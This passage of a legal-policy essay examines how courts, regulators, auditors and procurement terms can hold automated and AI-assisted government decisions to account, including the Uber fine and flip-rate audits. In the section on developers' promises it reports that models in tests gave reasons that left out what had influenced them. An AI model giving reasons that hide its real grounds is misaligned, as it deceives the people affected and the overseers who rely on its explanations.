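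Enforcing the duty requires a decision record, in which the institution stores the inputs, the version of the system, its output, the stated reasons and any changes a human made when the decision was made. In the disability case, the record might show that the system produced its score of 31 at 10:02, that a language model drafted the letter at 10:03, and that the official approved it unchanged at 10:04. If the agency then told the court that the official had carefully compared two medical opinions, the judge would have good reason to doubt it.

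The version of the system matters because suppliers keep updating their systems. A year later the same file may get a different score, and nobody can repeat the original calculation unless someone has kept the old version working. Preserving old software can be expensive, whereas storing text costs almost nothing. The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefit claims. Six months is also short compared with some legal disputes. CK, the Austrian who was refused a phone contract, was still in court more than five years after winning her first order.

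A claimant may also struggle to get the record. *Struggling to Combat the Code* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that no claimant in a British court had yet relied successfully on articles 14, 15 or 22 of the GDPR to challenge automated decision-making. If a government body says that a human was meaningfully involved, the claimant can rarely disprove it, because the body holds all the evidence. Departments also often refuse freedom of information requests about these systems, saying that disclosure would harm law enforcement.

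Counsel's *Good decision making* points out that benefits regulations entitle British claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. Claimants can therefore challenge an agency's failure to explain a decision without first proving that a machine made it.

### Did anyone check the machine?

Another tool in English law may help when an official follows a machine's advice. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. That left little time to choose pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan, but the House of Lords ruled against him.

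Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection of pupils would be satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a tolerable selection without the teachers.

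Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty to inquire also applies to AI-assisted decisions. When a system materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it must investigate depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. A benefits agency that follows a score without asking how often the score is wrong for people who have had spinal surgery is in much the same position as the education secretary.

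The duty is easy to meet. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the court said that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to find out. A challenger has to show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. In his textbook *Administrative Law*, he suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the ordinary test is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a recommendation, the more irrational it is for the authority to know nothing about the system's reliability.

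The difference would matter most when an agency had checked the system only superficially. Suppose it asked the supplier one question, received a brochure claiming 95 per cent accuracy, and stopped there. A cautious judge applying the ordinary test might accept that a reasonable authority could have done the same, but under Craig's approach she could ask why nobody had tried the system on the agency's own past claims. Such checks are probably more common than no check at all, so Craig's approach would help more people.

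Equality law already requires something similar. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered South Wales Police's use of facial recognition at public events. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the police failed to show that they had met their equality duty because they had not taken all reasonable steps to find out whether the system had been trained on unbiased data. Police forces have since tried to fix those procedural failings and keep using the technology.

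*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether claimants can use the *Tameside* duty and the equality duty against public bodies that fail to collect data on their own processes. One useful figure would be how often officials overrule an automated system. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe the well-documented tendency of human decision-makers to trust such systems too much, and an agency that has never counted how often its officials overrule the system cannot know whether they do so. A claimant who wins on this ground gets a better-tested system and a fresh decision, but she does not necessarily find out why the original decision went against her.

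Judges who hear these disputes will also decide what counts as an explanation. *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Deeks, 2019) argues that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic results, and that these demands will shape the kind of explanation software engineers build. A court might accept a counterfactual in a dispute over a small loan but require full test results before a parole board relies on a score. Deciding case by case lets courts fit the standard to the facts, but the standard develops slowly, and only from the cases people bring. Judges also depend on the experts the parties can afford.

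Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, nevertheless expects people in the United States to hold government AI to account mainly through lawsuits under existing law. Legislators struggle to define which software to regulate, and examples of serious harm are matched by examples of automation making government fairer or more accurate. He also warns that individual appeals against benefit decisions do little to fix a faulty system, and that well-resourced parties use accountability measures more readily than poor ones.

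### The fine on Uber

A regulator can deal with a whole system at once. In 2020 the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority took over the case. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest penalty so far under the GDPR (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

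The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports the Dutch authority's finding that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the low ratings continued, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority ruled that these were fully automated decisions, which article 22 of the GDPR restricts, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them, as article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the violations. It has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling.

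Uber calls the Dutch regulator's 825 million euro fine disproportionate. The regulator has not published how many drivers lost their accounts. The legal maximum is 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, regardless of the number of victims, and this fine came to about 1.85 per cent (PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026)).

In this case, the regulator could investigate the system from the inside, which a single driver can't do, and no driver had to pay a lawyer. But the fine came six years after the complaint, and the money goes to the state, so a driver who wants compensation still has to claim it separately. A large fine may also be overturned. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Between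 2018 and 2023, the Dutch authority imposed a fine in only 0.03 per cent of its cases.

The violation also depended on the "complete absence of human intervention", as the French authority CNIL puts it in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). The case would have been much harder if Uber had paid someone to click "confirm". Uber told reporters that its policies now include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Whether drivers get better reasons depends on how carefully the reviewers examine each case. The Dutch authority's strict draft guidance from 2025 requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when they should.

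An order to explain helps a rejected person more than a fine does. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores. But people have to know that they can ask. In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, also reported by PPC Land, almost 40 per cent of people did not know they could ask for a human to step in when software decides about them.

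### Change the reason and run it again

Courts and regulators mostly examine what an institution wrote. An auditor with access to the system can test whether the reasons in its letters are true. If the woman's letter says she lost because she can stand for half an hour, the auditor changes the file to five minutes and runs the system again. If the system still refuses her, some other ground was enough to defeat her claim. Over many letters, the auditor can calculate:

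flip rate = refusals that turn into approvals ÷ refusals rerun

Suppose 200 refusal letters cite standing time, and the system has learned a slightly odd rule. It refuses everyone whose savings exceed the legal limit and everyone who can stand for at least 15 minutes. In the northern district it also refuses people who can stand for between 10 and 15 minutes, though it approves such people elsewhere. The table shows how many refusals flip when the auditor changes different facts:

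| Fact changed | 120 people who can stand 15 minutes or more | 50 northerners who can stand 10 to 15 minutes | 30 people who can stand 15 minutes or more and have too much in savings | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing time | 120 | 50 | 0 | 170 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| District | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Standing time and savings | 120 | 50 | 30 | 200 |

Changing the standing time gives a flip rate of 170 ÷ 200, or 85 per cent. The 50 northerners pass this test, so the high rate doesn't show that their letters left out the district, which mattered just as much as their standing time. Their refusals are correct under the ten-minute rule, but people elsewhere get the benefit on the same facts.

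The 30 people with high savings fail the test even though their letters gave a true ground, because they lost on two grounds and removing one doesn't change the decision. The failure still matters, because someone in this group could win an appeal over her standing time and then lose over her savings.

The auditor finds the northern problem only if she thinks to change the district, and she discovers the role of savings only if she changes two facts together. A file with 20 facts has 190 pairs, before she considers groups of three. She also needs to rerun some files unchanged, because a language model can answer differently the second time. If 6 of the 200 refusals flip without any edits, some of the 170 flips are probably due to chance too. Finally, she has to edit the whole file consistently. If she changes the form to five minutes but leaves half an hour in the physiotherapist's report,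 the system may be reacting to the contradiction.

Once an auditor has access to the right version of the system, running a few hundred files costs little. An agency could even run the test before sending each letter and cite only factors that would have changed the result. This would improve its letters, but the agency could still choose the least embarrassing of several true reasons. The test also can't show an official's reasons if he decided the claim himself and had a language model write the letter, because no one can rerun his decision.

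### Looking at a sample of the files

For decisions in which a human took part, an auditor can decide a random sample of the cases again. Most people who lose never appeal, so this is often the only check on their cases. Suppose an agency has 10,000 uncontested refusals, and the auditor rechecks 200 and finds 12 wrong. That 6 per cent error rate suggests that about 600 people have lost money they were entitled to, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from roughly 300 to 1,000. At three hours a file, the audit takes 600 hours. The auditor should come from outside the agency, because internal reviewers can have a reason not to find mistakes, as the staff who checked draft rulings at the Board of Veterans' Appeals did.

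Deciding a case again shows whether the result was right, but not whether the official thought about the case. Samaha proposes "thoughtfulness audits" to check that. According to his abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, these audits and live explanations are among the most effective ways to reduce rubber-stamping, but also among the most expensive, while cheaper measures, such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods, achieve little. The judges in Liu's study did become less biased after a one-minute wait, but they had no recommendation to approve. Samaha adds that cheap machine-written reasons make rubber-stamping easier to hide.

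He doubts that auditors can verify thoughtfulness, but an agency could partly test for it by planting errors. Nevada's unemployment office might put 20 drafts with an obvious mistake, such as the wrong date of dismissal, into each referee's queue every month and count how many the referee signs. A referee who signs 15 of them is not reading carefully. The office would have to withdraw the planted drafts before they were sent out, and referees might learn to spot that kind of mistake and miss others.

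An audit also needs the support of someone with the power to impose it. Samaha notes, in a passage that Pasquale quotes, that the people who call for such measures often lack that power. A court can quash a ruling but cannot easily supervise a monthly test. A bad result may also mean only that the referees have too many cases. A review of Samaha's article, published on Jotwell, a site that recommends legal scholarship, points out that extra resources would often end rubber-stamping.

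### Terms to settle before buying

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. Houston's school district and Idaho's health department both found out too late that their suppliers would not let people see how the assessments worked. A purchase contract could require the supplier to:

- keep each version of the system in working order until every appeal that depends on it is over;
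- store the decision record in a form the agency can read without the supplier's help;
- let auditors and court experts rerun the system on altered files;
- let people see any manual or scoring guide the agency used in their cases.

These terms may raise the price or put off some bidders, and a small agency may not be able to insist on them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. A legislature could help by making the terms compulsory in every public purchase. Even then, a claimant normally can't enforce the terms because she isn't a party to the contract, so they help her only if the agency enforces them.

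Purchase terms also don't show when the software has changed the policy. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, gives the example of eCAT, a program that American disability examiners have to use when they first decide a claim. It takes them through the five steps in the regulations and turns their answers into the agency's official explanation. In one update, the Social Security Administration left the regulation as it was but changed the program so that examiners could not inadvertently use a particular rule to decide a claim.

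This exposes a weakness in holding an agency to its record. If the software does not allow a legally permissible argument, the argument never appears in the explanation, and a judge has no reason to ask why it is missing. She will assume that the examiner considered the matter and found nothing worth mentioning.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains immigrants in the United States, made a cruder change by removing "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could give. One study estimated that this halved releases. Talbert accepts that this is a clearer case than eCAT, because it eliminated a result and not just a way of reaching one. The eCAT update may simply have prevented mistakes.

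Talbert would treat software as a possible rule if officials must use it for decisions about legally protected interests, if it limits the lawful lines of reasoning available across cases, and if it shapes the official record. The agency should then disclose the design features that do this, and consider whether a major change requires public notice and a chance to comment. Small changes to screens and workflow would not count. Consultation can take months, which is a problem if the agency needs to correct an error. It also works only if someone outside the agency reads the notice and understands what the change will do. But if the immigration agency had announced that its software would never again recommend release, lawyers would have known at once what to challenge.

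### If the agency cannot produce its reasons

Legislatures could extend South Africa's presumption against unexplained decisions to decisions with incomplete records. If an agency could not show which version of a system it used, what data went in and what an official changed, the court would presume that the agency's refusal was unjustified unless the agency proved otherwise.

The same approach would help when an agency says that an official considered the file, which claimants find almost impossible to disprove. It should have to show when he opened the file, how long he spent on it and whether he ever departs from the system's recommendation. The agency can collect these facts automatically, and they are better evidence than his signature that he thought about the claim, though they do not prove it.

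A default in the challenger's favour costs money because some people who do not qualify will win. Suppose an agency loses the records for 50 benefit refusals, 35 of them correct. Unless it can prove those 35 another way, it must pay benefits to 35 people who should not have them. That gives it a strong incentive to keep its records, and it can limit the cost by reviewing the awards later. The default suits benefits, fines and tax demands best. It works poorly where a third person would suffer, as with a permit to pollute, or where supply is limited. If a city has money for only ten grants and loses a baker's file, it can't give her an eleventh, but it can have someone else reconsider her application.

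The presumption should depend on the record behind an agency's letter of reasons as well as on the letter itself. An agency with a language model can always produce a letter, so a presumption that applies only when reasons are missing would apply to fewer and fewer agencies as language models spread.

### What developers promise

Some AI companies publish standards for how their models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, a model's visible reasoning should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. A model that met that standard when deciding a benefit claim would give its actual reasons for the decision.

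These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, but in tests, the reasons earlier models gave often left out what had influenced them. The standards also allow one-sided writing. Under Anthropic's standard, a model isn't lying when it argues a case at a user's request, since nobody takes the text as the model's own view. An official could therefore decide to refuse a claim, ask a model for the best argument for refusing it, and send the result to the claimant as his own reasons. He would be deceiving the claimant even though the model had complied with its standard.

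A developer's promise does not give the claimant a right either. She has no contract with the company, which can change its standard at any time. OpenAI's foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, but the model normally gets its instructions from the agency, whose interests conflict with hers. The promise becomes more useful if the agency writes it into the purchase contract along with a test, such as a minimum flip rate, and can withhold payment when the model fails.

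### Who will bring the case

Most of these remedies still need someone to start the process, and few people who lose a benefit or are turned down for a job can do that alone. Lawyers funded by legal aid won the Arkansas cases. England removed most advice on welfare benefits from its legal aid scheme in 2013, although some funding remains for judicial review. Legal aid may therefore pay for a claimant to argue in the High Court that an agency never tested its system, but not for help writing the letter that would have corrected her file.

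Groups can spread the cost of a complaint. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain for people who authorise them, as the French association did for Uber's drivers. Claims for compensation are harder to combine. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because each user would have had to prove their own loss. People refused by the same software also have different losses. A court can still declare for all of them that the practice was unlawful, which would stop it, but lawyers who are paid a share of the damages have little reason to take a case that seeks only a declaration.

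An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies for free, and complainants do not need a lawyer. The ombudsman can also examine the system that led to a complaint, but can usually only recommend a remedy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI and that no single body coordinates them, so British complainants may not know where to turn.

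Ombudsmen also depend on what agencies tell them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The royal commission later found that officials had misled the investigators. An ombudsman with the power to take the decision records and rerun a sample of cases would have depended much less on the officials' honesty.
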